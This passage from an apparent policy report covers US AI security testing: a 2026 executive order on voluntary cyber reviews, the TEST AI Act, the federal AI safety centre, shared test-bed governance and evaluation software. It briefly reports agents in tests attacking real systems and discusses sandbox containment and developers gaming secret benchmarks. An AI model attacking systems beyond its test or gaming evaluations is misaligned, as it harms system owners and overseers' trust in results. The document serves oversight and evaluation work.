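On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second route for models to reach the government through an executive order. Anthropic had recently revealed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported that Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the order would weaken the United States in its competition with China. The final order gives the government at most 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The administration also considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

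The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns these tasks to the agencies. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

| Lead | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems | 2 July 2026 |
| Department of War | Give priority to the cyber defence of its own systems | 2 July 2026 |
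| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Issue directives to civilian agencies, expand defensive AI tools and help others obtain them | 2 July 2026 |
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | 2 July 2026 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | 2 July 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August 2026 |
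| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for access to models | 1 August 2026 |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking | None |

The benchmarking process measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The partners are meant to use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

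Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. Business Standard described them as coming before public release, which may be later. If a company planned to supply its partners on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be taking part. A month is long enough for experts to question a model and for agents to attack simulated networks many times, but too short for a trial with people, such as the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

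Under the 2024 memorandum, Commerce negotiates access to models and leads unclassified cyber evaluations, but under the order, Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework and only have to consult Commerce, through NIST. The order doesn't name DOE, although the lead agencies can involve others "as appropriate". The two documents don't contradict each other, because the NSA's benchmarks are classified and Commerce's cyber tests are not. A developer could still receive two requests for the same model, and might satisfy the one that matters more to its government sales.

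DOE does have a role under the national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the energy and defence secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. Executive Order 14409 does not cover biological and nuclear risks, so for those the government still depends on Commerce's agreements and the laboratories' own contacts.

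The Congressional Research Service raised several other problems. A major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. Agencies must pay for the work from existing funds, and Treasury did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Secret details of many companies' models would also be an attractive target if the government stored them together.

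It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews will feel to companies. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. But the Congressional Research Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That suspension may lead companies to submit their next models early, which would help the testers, but it may also make them more careful about what they tell the testers.

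### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed at the start of August that the agencies had finished the framework on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the voluntary tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text.

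Outsiders can therefore read the order's instructions to the agencies but not the plan the agencies designed, although the press has reported some of its contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the plan will exempt lower-cost "open" models. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), repeating what three sources told Axios, reported the same exemption. It added that the government will keep models in secure environments during the review, that several officials will have access, and that the developer's employees will face limits on using the model for up to 30 days.

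The limit on employee use would go well beyond the order, which asks only for government access. Companies use new models for their own programming and research, so a month without one could cost more than the test itself. The limit would also reduce the risk that a dangerous model causes harm inside the company before anyone has finished examining it. Because the account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, developers should see the framework before planning around the limit.

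The exemption covers open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing these models before release is especially valuable because a developer can't take the weights back afterwards and users can remove the safeguards. A month's delay may be hardest on small developers, though, and the government has little hope of reviewing models from foreign companies. A better rule would apply the same threshold to every model, so that open models too weak to be dangerous would pass quickly and strong ones would get the most careful test.

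Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, while many of its details stay confidential. The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tasks secret, since criminals could learn from them. But the government could still publish the rules for testing, including who may ask for a test, how long it lasts, who sees the result and what happens when a model does badly.

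The rules for choosing trusted partners should also be public. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the order for setting no criteria, and proposed that NIST publish some after consulting the NSA and CISA. Under the order, CISA should help operators, including local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models. But a small utility that wants early access to protect its control room currently cannot check whether it would qualify.

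### The TEST AI Act

Executive orders and memorandums can end when the president or a department changes policy. Two bills in Congress would give the work a firmer basis. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), bill S. 1633, deals directly with test beds. Senator Luján introduced it on 7 May 2025 with two Republicans and two other Democrats.

The bill defines a test bed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functions, performance and security. Its main provision is a pilot programme in which NIST, coordinating with DOE, would use test beds to find out whether it is feasible and advisable to develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use. NIST would test, revise the standards and retest, and people from government, companies and universities would review the results.

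To support the pilot, Commerce and DOE would have to sign a memorandum that ensures NIST and other agencies have access to DOE's resources, staff and facilities. The 2024 memorandum would probably not be enough, because DOE promised only its best effort in it. But the bill lets the secretary of energy decide what access is necessary, so DOE could still refuse a request for a busy supercomputer. The departments would review the new memorandum within two years of the pilot's start and every two years after that.

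Commerce would then set up a working group of at most ten members, with representatives of Commerce, DOE, NIST, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not join. The group would write and publish a strategy for standards on reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security, privacy and bias, and on the limits within which a system should operate. It would also choose the first applications and decide how to judge the pilot. NIST and DOE would build the test beds according to this strategy, and NIST could hire outside experts.

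| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest day after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and DOE sign a memorandum | 180 days after enactment | 180 |
| Commerce sets up the working group | 90 days after the memorandum | 270 |
| The group completes its strategy | One year after it begins | 635 |
| NIST and DOE develop the test beds | Two years after enactment | 730 |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the first demonstration and set of standards | Depends on the demonstration |

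If everybody used all the time allowed, NIST would have 95 days between receiving the strategy and finishing the test beds. It could adapt existing facilities in that time, such as Livermore's Mjölnir, but could hardly build a new one. The working group could give NIST more time by publishing a short first strategy within a few months and adding to it later.

The bill also authorises no money, and NIST would not recommend funding until its report to Congress, after the first demonstration. The bill gives NIST no power to make developers provide their models. Because the pilot covers systems that federal agencies use, the government could ask for access when it buys a product. A federal power agency could ask for access to the grid assistant before buying it, but a private utility's assistant would fall outside the pilot.

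### The House bill on the centre

The other bill would write CAISSI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032.

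An authorisation limits how much Congress may provide later, and a separate spending law has to supply the money. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called even its limit "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it without endangering the bill.

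After the committee vote, the House bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate. The Senate had sent the TEST AI Act to its commerce committee when Luján introduced it. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader AI bill that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Combining the centre with the override could attract supporters who care mainly about state laws, but it could lose members who like the centre and want the states to keep their powers.

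The bills would work better together, because the House bill would give the centre legal standing and the Senate bill would give NIST a claim on DOE's facilities. Neither would help a standing test bed much without several years of actual funding.

### CAISSI in autumn 2026

For now the centre has much less money than Obernolte thinks it needs. Congress provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal year 2026. In November the Associated Press still reported the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

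CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and the head of NIST was filling the post as well. This affects CAISI's partners, because someone doing both jobs has less time to call a developer who is late with a model or to argue with the NSA about who tests it first.

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it has stopped. Agencies that take part in joint tests may still see results under their own agreements, but utilities, universities and the public may not. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards.

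Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. CNA reported in October, citing The Information, that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

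The Super Intelligence Force now coordinates AI policy across the government. President Trump announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* named the group's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Neither Commerce nor DOE, the two departments in the 2024 memorandum, is represented among its leaders.

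### Independence and influence

Critics fear that political staff could change CAISI's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. They told the Associated Press that this could affect decisions on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued more broadly that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and so neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

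Others see an advantage in the change, because officials who work near the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Test results are of little use if nobody consults the office that holds them, and the White House could settle a dispute between Commerce and the NSA that the 2024 memorandum cannot. The White House also prepares the president's budget request, but Congress decides on the money, and some of its members had already begun to ask why the centre had gone quiet.

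There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but with publication stopped, outsiders would have difficulty noticing if someone had. The critics' case is therefore strongest on secrecy, and the administration could answer much of it without moving anyone back to Commerce. CAISSI could publish its unclassified results on a fixed schedule, with its methods and the names of those who approved any change to a report. Outsiders could then see if the White House had a finding removed.

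Meanwhile, companies are arranging more tests of their own. In September the largest developers signed a voluntary pact with Trump that includes outside auditors, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked what role government testing has if companies also choose their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that government testers, unlike private auditors, can use classified nuclear research and don't depend on the company for a contract. A company can't dismiss them for a bad result, although under the present agreements it can stop sending them models.

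A laboratory that shares a test bed with CAISI can partly protect itself by keeping its own copy of the test records and agreeing beforehand that it may publish unclassified results after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the partners give a written security reason to wait. The 2024 memorandum has no such clause, but the departments could add one by mutual consent.

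## How one facility can serve many users

A test bed with dozens of users needs more rules than an agreement between two partners. Besides publication, the rules must cover who may apply, who ranks the requests, who pays, who owns the data and who is liable for damage. Governments already run shared facilities under such rules, mostly for science or product development, and an AI safety test bed could borrow from them.

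The Department of Energy opens some of its laboratories' largest machines, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, to outside researchers as "user facilities". The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and NSF's planned AI infrastructure hubs share computing among researchers. The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) let companies try AI products on farms and in hospitals, factories and cities.

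| | DOE user facilities | NAIRR and NSF's hubs | EU testing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone, whatever their nationality or employer | NAIRR: researchers and educators based in the US. Hubs: mainly members of the regional consortium | Companies and research organisations in the EU and associated countries |
| Who ranks requests | Independent reviewers judge merit, and staff check safety | Each hub proposes its own method | At TEF-Health, the site accepts each request and negotiates a contract |
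| Who pays | DOE if the user will publish, otherwise the user | NAIRR: federal agencies and private partners. Hubs: the consortium buys computing and NSF pays for staff and training | The EU pays half and other, mostly public, funders pay half. Large companies pay a listed price |
| Data and inventions | The government waives patent rights in non-proprietary work | Each hub's own rules | Users keep what they bring and what they create |
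| Publication | Users publish in return for free access | NSF counts scientific output as a success | Results stay with the company |

### DOE user facilities

The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists six conditions for a user facility. It must be open to everyone regardless of nationality or employer, and it must allocate its time by merit. It must charge nothing for work users intend to publish, but recover the full cost of proprietary work, which the user keeps private. It must also have enough resources for people to work safely, support an organisation that represents its users, and not compete with services that private companies already offer.

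Each facility calls for proposals at regular intervals. Independent reviewers judge the proposals' scientific merit, and the facility's staff check that the proposed work is safe and feasible. The staff then help successful applicants prepare for their visit. The DOE's *Office of Science Designation of a User Facility Memo* allows a facility to evaluate proprietary proposals separately and keep some time outside the open competition, for example as a reserve for its director to allocate.

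Basing the price of a test on whether the user publishes the results would suit AI safety well. A university team that promised to publish how often the grid assistant overloads a line would use the facility for free, while a vendor that wanted to keep its results private would pay the full cost. The vendor could still buy private tests until it got a good result and then apply for a free, published test. To prevent this, the facility could publish a list of all its tests, including the private ones, without their results.

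Some of the other rules suit AI safety testing less well. Reviewers of scientific proposals tend to favour new ideas, but repeating last year's test on this year's model is often more useful for safety. Regular calls for proposals are also too slow for a model that the government may have for only 30 days, the limit in Executive Order 14409. A director's reserve could cover both repeat tests and urgent ones. Opening the facility to everyone would be unwise if the model had reduced safeguards or the test included working cyberattacks. An agency with classified results would fit neither price category, because it can't publish and has no product to protect. A shared test bed could charge such agencies a fixed yearly contribution under a third category.

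### Shared computing

NAIRR began in January 2024, when NSF, other federal agencies and private companies pooled computers, data, models and training for researchers. It initially had four parts: open research, secure research, software and teaching. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) describes the department's contribution to the secure part, which it led with the National Institutes of Health. DOE delayed its planned retirement of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and kept it running until October 2024. Researchers on Summit could also use CITADEL, a system for analysing veterans' health records without exposing them.

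The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk. It was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run the new operations centre with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will run a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train and support users.

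A test bed needs computing power to run the grid assistant through thousands of simulated storms. But a researcher with time on a NAIRR machine would still lack the digital twin of the grid, a harness, held-back data and operators to take part in the tests. Nobody at the computing centre would decide what counts as a failure or keep the same test available for next year's model. NAIRR's secure part comes closest to a test bed because it gives researchers a controlled place to use sensitive records.

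NSF's hubs (NSF 26-513) will divide costs differently. Each hub is a consortium of universities, which NSF encourages to bring in companies, philanthropists and state governments. The consortium must raise all the money for machines, data, software and cloud services. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training, and expects to give about ten hubs between $4 million and $12 million each over five years. Applicants must submit evidence, such as letters of commitment or suppliers' quotes, that their partners will pay for the computing for all five years.

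Each consortium must also explain how members will request computing time and who will make the main decisions, so ten hubs could have ten different systems. A team that wanted to run the same test in several states might have to apply several times, and could receive a different amount of computing in each. NSF plans to judge the hubs by measures such as scientific output, the number of people trained and how much the equipment is used, none of which would encourage them to test AI for safety.

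A hub could still be a good base for a test bed. NSF is paying for system administrators, cybersecurity specialists and advisers who help scientists use the machines, all of whom a test bed also needs. A state could pay for the missing parts, such as a simulated control room and staff to design the tests. This might be a practical next step for teams with NSF planning grants for AI-ready test beds, since they haven't been promised money to build them.

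Available computing power may limit which models researchers can test. Ellen Zegura, then head of NSF's computing directorate, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest end. This matters more for a large open model that testers must run themselves than for a closed model, which runs on the developer's computers.

### Europe's testing facilities

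The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are closer to a shared test bed for AI, because they supply places to test as well as computers. The four TEFs cover agriculture, health care, manufacturing, and cities and communities. They help companies test AI products that already work in the laboratory under realistic conditions. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* gives their budgets as €40 million to €60 million each, over €220 million in total. Together they have sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*.

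Each TEF is a network of "nodes", which are usually existing facilities such as hospitals or experimental farms. Smaller sites called satellites can add other conditions, such as a different type of soil. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* reproduces the Commission's original plan, which set aside about €5 million of EU money for a typical node. The node had to secure an equal amount from its own government or another source before it applied. The money could pay for staff, software and robots but not for buildings. A country could have only one node in each sector, and it could not reserve the node for its own companies.

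Each node draws up a price list. Large companies pay the list price, while small and medium-sized ones get a discount or pay nothing. EU rules on state aid treat the discount as a subsidy, so the node must record it. For example, if a test's list price is €20,000 and a small company pays €4,000, the company has received €16,000 in aid. Prices vary between countries because costs do. Companies usually pay for their own travel, but every node must also offer remote access.

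At TEF-Health, a company requests a service through an online portal. Once the site accepts, the site and the company negotiate and sign a contract, and both fill in an evaluation form after the work. Sites list 346 services in the public catalogue. The network has contracted for 158 pieces of work and served 100 organisations, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, according to TEF-Health's *Impact*, an undated page of running totals. Only 23 of the 158, about 15%, were for a company in a different country from the site.

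The agricultural TEF had supported 175 clients by November 2025, according to Interreg Central Europe's *Agrifood TEF* (2025). The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) counted 311 users for all four TEFs by the end of 2024, but recorded only 53 of them as small or medium-sized companies. This is a much lower share than TEF-Health reports, perhaps because the TEFs did not record every user's size or counted users differently.

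DOE has had similar trouble with user counts. The DOE Office of Science's *SC User Statistics Memorandum* warned that a facility's wish to "maximize the perceived impact" of its work can affect its figures, and set common rules for counting users. The TEFs would benefit from similar rules, because users, clients and contracted services are different things.

There is little evidence yet of what users gain. The Commission's evaluation found no systematic data on benefits and offered one example instead. Median Technologies, a French company that uses AI to read medical scans, asked TEF-Health to assess how it develops and evaluates its systems. LNE, the French measurement laboratory, reviewed the company's documents and found that some information was missing. The review helped the company prepare for certification but did not test the AI. TEF-Health also reports that products advance by an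 average of 0.9 steps on a nine-step scale of technical readiness, but there is no comparison group to show how far they would have advanced without its help.

The TEFs also started small and late. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the EU had committed €110.8 million to them, about 7% of the €1.5 billion it had envisaged in 2018. None was fully operational when it launched in 2023, and the manufacturing TEF expected to be fully operational for only three of its five years. Free services end when the funding does, and each TEF had to submit a business plan for the years after that. Small companies that came for free tests may not return if they have to pay a high price.

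A TEF's main customer is the developer. If the company behind the grid assistant got a bad result, it could keep the result private and sell the product anyway. A utility would be protected only if it asked for the test report before buying. The TEFs are not certification bodies. According to Ideal-ist, which lists EU funding calls, the EU has planned a separate scheme to give independent technical advice to the authorities that enforce the AI Act and to train their staff. A safety test bed could serve both groups by giving small companies a discount in return for permission to publish a short summary of the result.

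### Ownership, liability and publication

Ownership is simplest to settle for what each side brings to a test. The developer keeps its model, and the utility keeps its control records. TEF-Health does not share a user's data without consent, and users own the inventions they make during a test. US practice is similar for open research. Berkeley Lab's *Designated User Facility Agreements* (2021) lists a waiver of the government's patent rights for non-proprietary work at user facilities.

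It is harder to decide who should own the test records. If the developer owned them outright, the facility could not compare this year's assistant with next year's. Under a contract, the developer could get a copy of its own results while the facility keeps the full logs and sole ownership of the test tasks. The facility would also need permission to reuse the logs after the developer leaves.

Both DOE facilities and the TEFs deal with users through contracts, which are also the natural place to settle liability. A grid test could cause at least three kinds of damage. The assistant could send a command that burns out a transformer, the facility could leak a utility's confidential records, or a utility could buy the assistant because of a good result and then suffer a blackout. It would be reasonable for the developer to pay for the transformer if it had hidden a known fault, and for the facility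 to pay if the facility's safety switch had failed. The facility should pay for a leak from its own computers. For the blackout, the test report should state exactly which version the staff tested and under what conditions, and should not promise that the product is safe elsewhere.

US agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. A developer or utility that lends expensive equipment may therefore need its own insurance. The partners should agree on who would pay for an accident before the first test, since each will have a reason to blame the others after one happens.

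Publication rules can vary with the risk. The facility could publish routine failure rates soon after a test, and security flaws once the developer has had time to fix them. For a test related to nuclear weapons, it might publish only the date and the name of the model. The developer could point out errors and trade secrets before publication, but someone else should make the final decision.

### One centre, a federation or a hub

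In a central facility, everyone uses the same equipment and staff, as at a DOE user facility. This makes results easier to compare, and it is often the only affordable choice for equipment such as a high-voltage test grid. The main risk is a bottleneck, since all the users wait in one queue and one broken transformer can stop every test.

A federation is a group of sites that run their own tests under common rules. Each TEF is a federation, so one hospital could specialise in cancer and another in care for the elderly. If one site closes, the others can continue. But their results may not be comparable, because the sites differ in equipment, staff and patients as well as in the products they test. Each site could regularly test the same reference model to show users how much the site itself affects the results. The safety institutes' joint tests, covered in a later section, offer more direct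 evidence on whether common rules work.

Federations also need somebody to do the shared work. The European Court of Auditors criticised the lack of a body to coordinate the TEFs with the EU's other AI facilities. The EU has since funded a body to coordinate the TEFs with each other. Adra's *CoordinaTEF* describes that body's job as finding problems that the four TEFs share and helping them avoid duplicated effort.

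The third arrangement is a hub that receives requests and sends each to a specialised site. NAIRR's operations centre does some of this for computing. For the grid assistant, a hub could send the cyberattack tests to Livermore, the physical tests to Idaho and the trials with operators to a university. Users would deal with one office, and secret data could stay where it is. The auditors viewed the US plan for NAIRR favourably. It included a single portal, one administering agency, a steering board and a user committee.

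The risk is that everyone comes to depend on the hub. If it loses its funding or its director, the sites still have their equipment but may have no requests or agreements with developers. A hub can also send a request to the wrong site or combine the results badly. The sites can protect themselves by keeping copies of their records and the right to accept requests directly. They could also agree in advance which site would take over the hub's work.

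A hub probably suits national security tests best, because the secrets and the experts are already at different laboratories. A federation is better for hospitals or farms, where testers also want to study local conditions.

### What sharing saves

In this example, which uses invented figures, five agencies each run eight test campaigns a year. If each has its own facility, it pays $6 million a year to keep it open and $0.2 million per campaign. A shared facility costs $12 million a year to keep open and $0.3 million per campaign. The cost per campaign is higher because staff must adapt the equipment to different users.

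| Invented yearly costs | Five separate facilities | One shared facility |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the facilities open | 5 × $6 million = $30 million | $12 million |
| 40 campaigns | 40 × $0.2 million = $8 million | 40 × $0.3 million = $12 million |
| Total | $38 million | $24 million |

Sharing saves $14 million a year. It would save money as long as the shared facility's cost per campaign stayed below $0.65 million, because $12 million plus 40 campaigns at that price comes to $38 million. With only two agencies, sharing would lose money, since the shared facility would cost $16.8 million and separate ones $15.2 million. With three, it would save $3.6 million.

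The facility must also decide what "full cost" means for a company. One more campaign adds only $0.3 million in costs, but the average campaign costs $0.6 million once fixed costs are included. If the company paid only $0.3 million, the agencies would be subsidising its private test. Under DOE's rule, the facility would charge about $0.6 million.

The sum leaves out waiting time. Suppose each campaign takes a week on average and the facility is open for 50 weeks a year. Forty campaigns would then fill 80% of its time. If requests arrive at random and campaigns vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four weeks. Five more campaigns a year would raise the average wait to nine weeks.

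Every agency will want to test a new model on the day it becomes available, so requests will arrive together rather than at random. If a shared facility ran one campaign at a time and each took exactly a week, the fifth agency would finish on day 35, too late for a 30-day review like the one in Executive Order 14409. Five separate facilities could all finish in the first week if the developer could support them at the same time.

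The estimate also leaves out the cost of security clearances. If even a few campaigns are classified, the staff who run them need clearances, and the technicians who repair the equipment may need them too. An agency may insist on its own checks before letting another agency's staff see its questions. If these requirements raised the cost of every campaign to $0.5 million, the shared facility would cost $32 million and the saving would fall to $6 million. Separating the classified work would limit the extra cost to the classified campaigns.

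The agencies would also lose independent second results, which separate facilities provide only when two of them test the same system. The agencies could keep one of the old facilities open to repeat eight of the 40 campaigns, at a cost of $7.6 million a year. Together with the clearances, this would bring the total to $39.6 million, slightly more than the cost of five separate facilities. Buying the eight repeats from an outside laboratory would be cheaper. At $0.6 million each, they would cost $4.8 million and bring the total to $36.8 million.

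## Shared software, held-back data and containment

An outside laboratory needs the same software to repeat another facility's tests, because two competent teams given only a written instruction to "test the grid assistant in an ice storm" would build different tests. The two facilities must also agree on who keeps the test questions secret and who contains the agents. Containment became urgent in the summer of 2026, when agents in tests at several organisations attacked real systems.

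### What two sites must have in common

For the grid assistant, a task consists of a storm scenario, the state of the grid when the storm begins, the assistant's instructions and the documents it may read. Both sites should load these from the same files. If an engineer at the second site rebuilds the scenario by hand and leaves out one misleading alarm, the second test will be easier, and people may not notice. The assistant must also have the same tools at both sites, since with a load calculator it will avoid overloads that it would cause without one.

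Settings, which are easier to overlook, include the exact version of the model, the amount of randomness in its answers, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and computing. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. The number of attempts can matter even more. If the assistant restores power in 30% of independent attempts, a site that allows one attempt will report 30%, while a site that counts any success in five attempts will report 83%.

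The logs should record every instruction, tool call, answer and error in one format. When two sites get different results, engineers can then compare the runs step by step. They may find, for example, that the simulator crashed at one site and the harness counted the crash as the assistant's failure.

Some scoring rules are simple to share because a program can apply them, for example by checking whether any line carried too much current. Others require judgement, such as deciding whether the assistant warned the operator clearly enough. Testers often use another language model to make these judgements. Both sites then need the same grading model and instructions, and people should grade a sample of the answers to check the model's grading.

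Although the sites share all this, their equipment will differ. Each site needs an adapter, a small program that turns a standard command such as "open line 12" into the form its simulator or switchgear accepts. Engineers could mistake a fault in the adapter for one in the assistant, so they should check the adapter with a fixed list of commands before any model arrives.

### Inspect, the Engineering Playbook and Dioptra

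UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for evaluating AI models, in May 2024. A researcher supplies a model, a set of tasks, any tools the model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect runs the tasks and produces scores, comparisons between models and detailed logs. The software has more than 240 contributors, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

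When a model uses a tool, for example to run a program it has written, UK AISI carries out the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. This is unrelated to a regulatory sandbox. UK AISI considers sandboxes critical for agents because the commands come directly from the system under test, and it has released a toolkit for building sandboxes.

Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, built its own platform on top of Inspect. Other government bodies also use Inspect, so a new test bed that adopted it could exchange tasks with several organisations straight away. UK AISI chose these examples to promote its software, but replacing a working system takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision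 to switch is stronger evidence than praise would be. Everyone who uses Inspect also shares its bugs, although somebody is more likely to find them because the code is open and has many contributors.

Besides Inspect, a test bed needs somewhere to run untrusted programs, computers that can host large models, and a way to track what researchers send to AI companies. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, describes this infrastructure in five layers.

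| Layer | What it provides | Possible use in a grid test bed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Repeatable tests that work with different companies' models and with agents | Run the same storm on three rival assistants |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the work | Keep the assistant's commands inside the digital twin |
| Connect | A control point between researchers and the companies whose models they use | Record what the testers send to each company and what it costs |
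| Run | The researcher's computer, data and processing power, and a route to a finished application | Give a visiting utility engineer a ready workspace |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for the largest open-weight models | Host an open model that is too big for the site's own machines |

An organisation can use the Playbook to get a design that suits its needs and staff, with links to open code where it exists. It would have to write or buy the rest. UK AISI spent two years building these systems on a budget that few test beds will have, so a university with three engineers would do better to adopt one layer at a time, which the Playbook allows. UK AISI calls the guide a snapshot and plans to keep changing it, so partners should record which version they follow.

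Dioptra, free software that NIST released in July 2024, has a narrower purpose. Testers choose an AI system and a type of attack, and Dioptra helps them measure how much the attack degrades the system's performance. Suppose a model finds damaged insulators in 95% of drone photographs, but in only 60% after an attacker subtly alters the pictures. A utility can compare this loss of 35 percentage points with the loss for a rival model. A utility that doesn't want to upload its model to Livermore's Mjölnir can download Dioptra instead.

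### Who keeps the test questions

The software can be public, but some of the tasks should stay secret because developers may train their models on anything they find online, deliberately or by accident. Testers can check for this by writing two equally difficult sets of storm scenarios and publishing only one. If a model handles 80% of the public scenarios and 60% of the secret ones, most of the gap is probably due to memorization.

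Someone other than the developer has to keep the held-back test data. NIST took on this role in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a "sequestered testbed environment" (NIST, 2026). Developers submit their models to be run on data they never see. Organisations can also provide a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models perform the task. For example, a utility could find out which model best interprets its control records without giving the records to an AI company.

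According to its *AITE FAQ*, NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. However, NIST's plan lists adequate security for controlled operational data as a goal for the finished programme, so a utility should ask whether the present system is ready for real control records. NIST will publish the results, naming each model and giving its score and the uncertainty.

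AITE is still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. The evaluation period began in August. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has set no dates, since growth depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST also warns users not to expect similar results on new data. The first tests measure how well models perform rather than how safe they are, but the arrangement would work equally well for safety tests.

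A voluntary test with public scores will mostly attract developers who expect to do well. Developers can also learn about a secret test from its scores. If a company submitted 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score had a standard error of two points, the best score would on average be nearly four points too high. The custodian should publish every score and limit how often a company may submit.

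Many developers won't hand over their best models. The testers must then send their questions to the company's computers and rely on a contract that forbids the company to keep them. NIST (2026) has begun a collaboration on the competing requirements of AI developers, data owners and researchers. In the meantime, a custodian can limit the damage from a leak by using only some of its secret questions with each such company.

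### A company as custodian

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published its results on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67% right. With 600 questions, chance alone can move a score by about four points either way, so a model that scored 64% might be as good as the leader.

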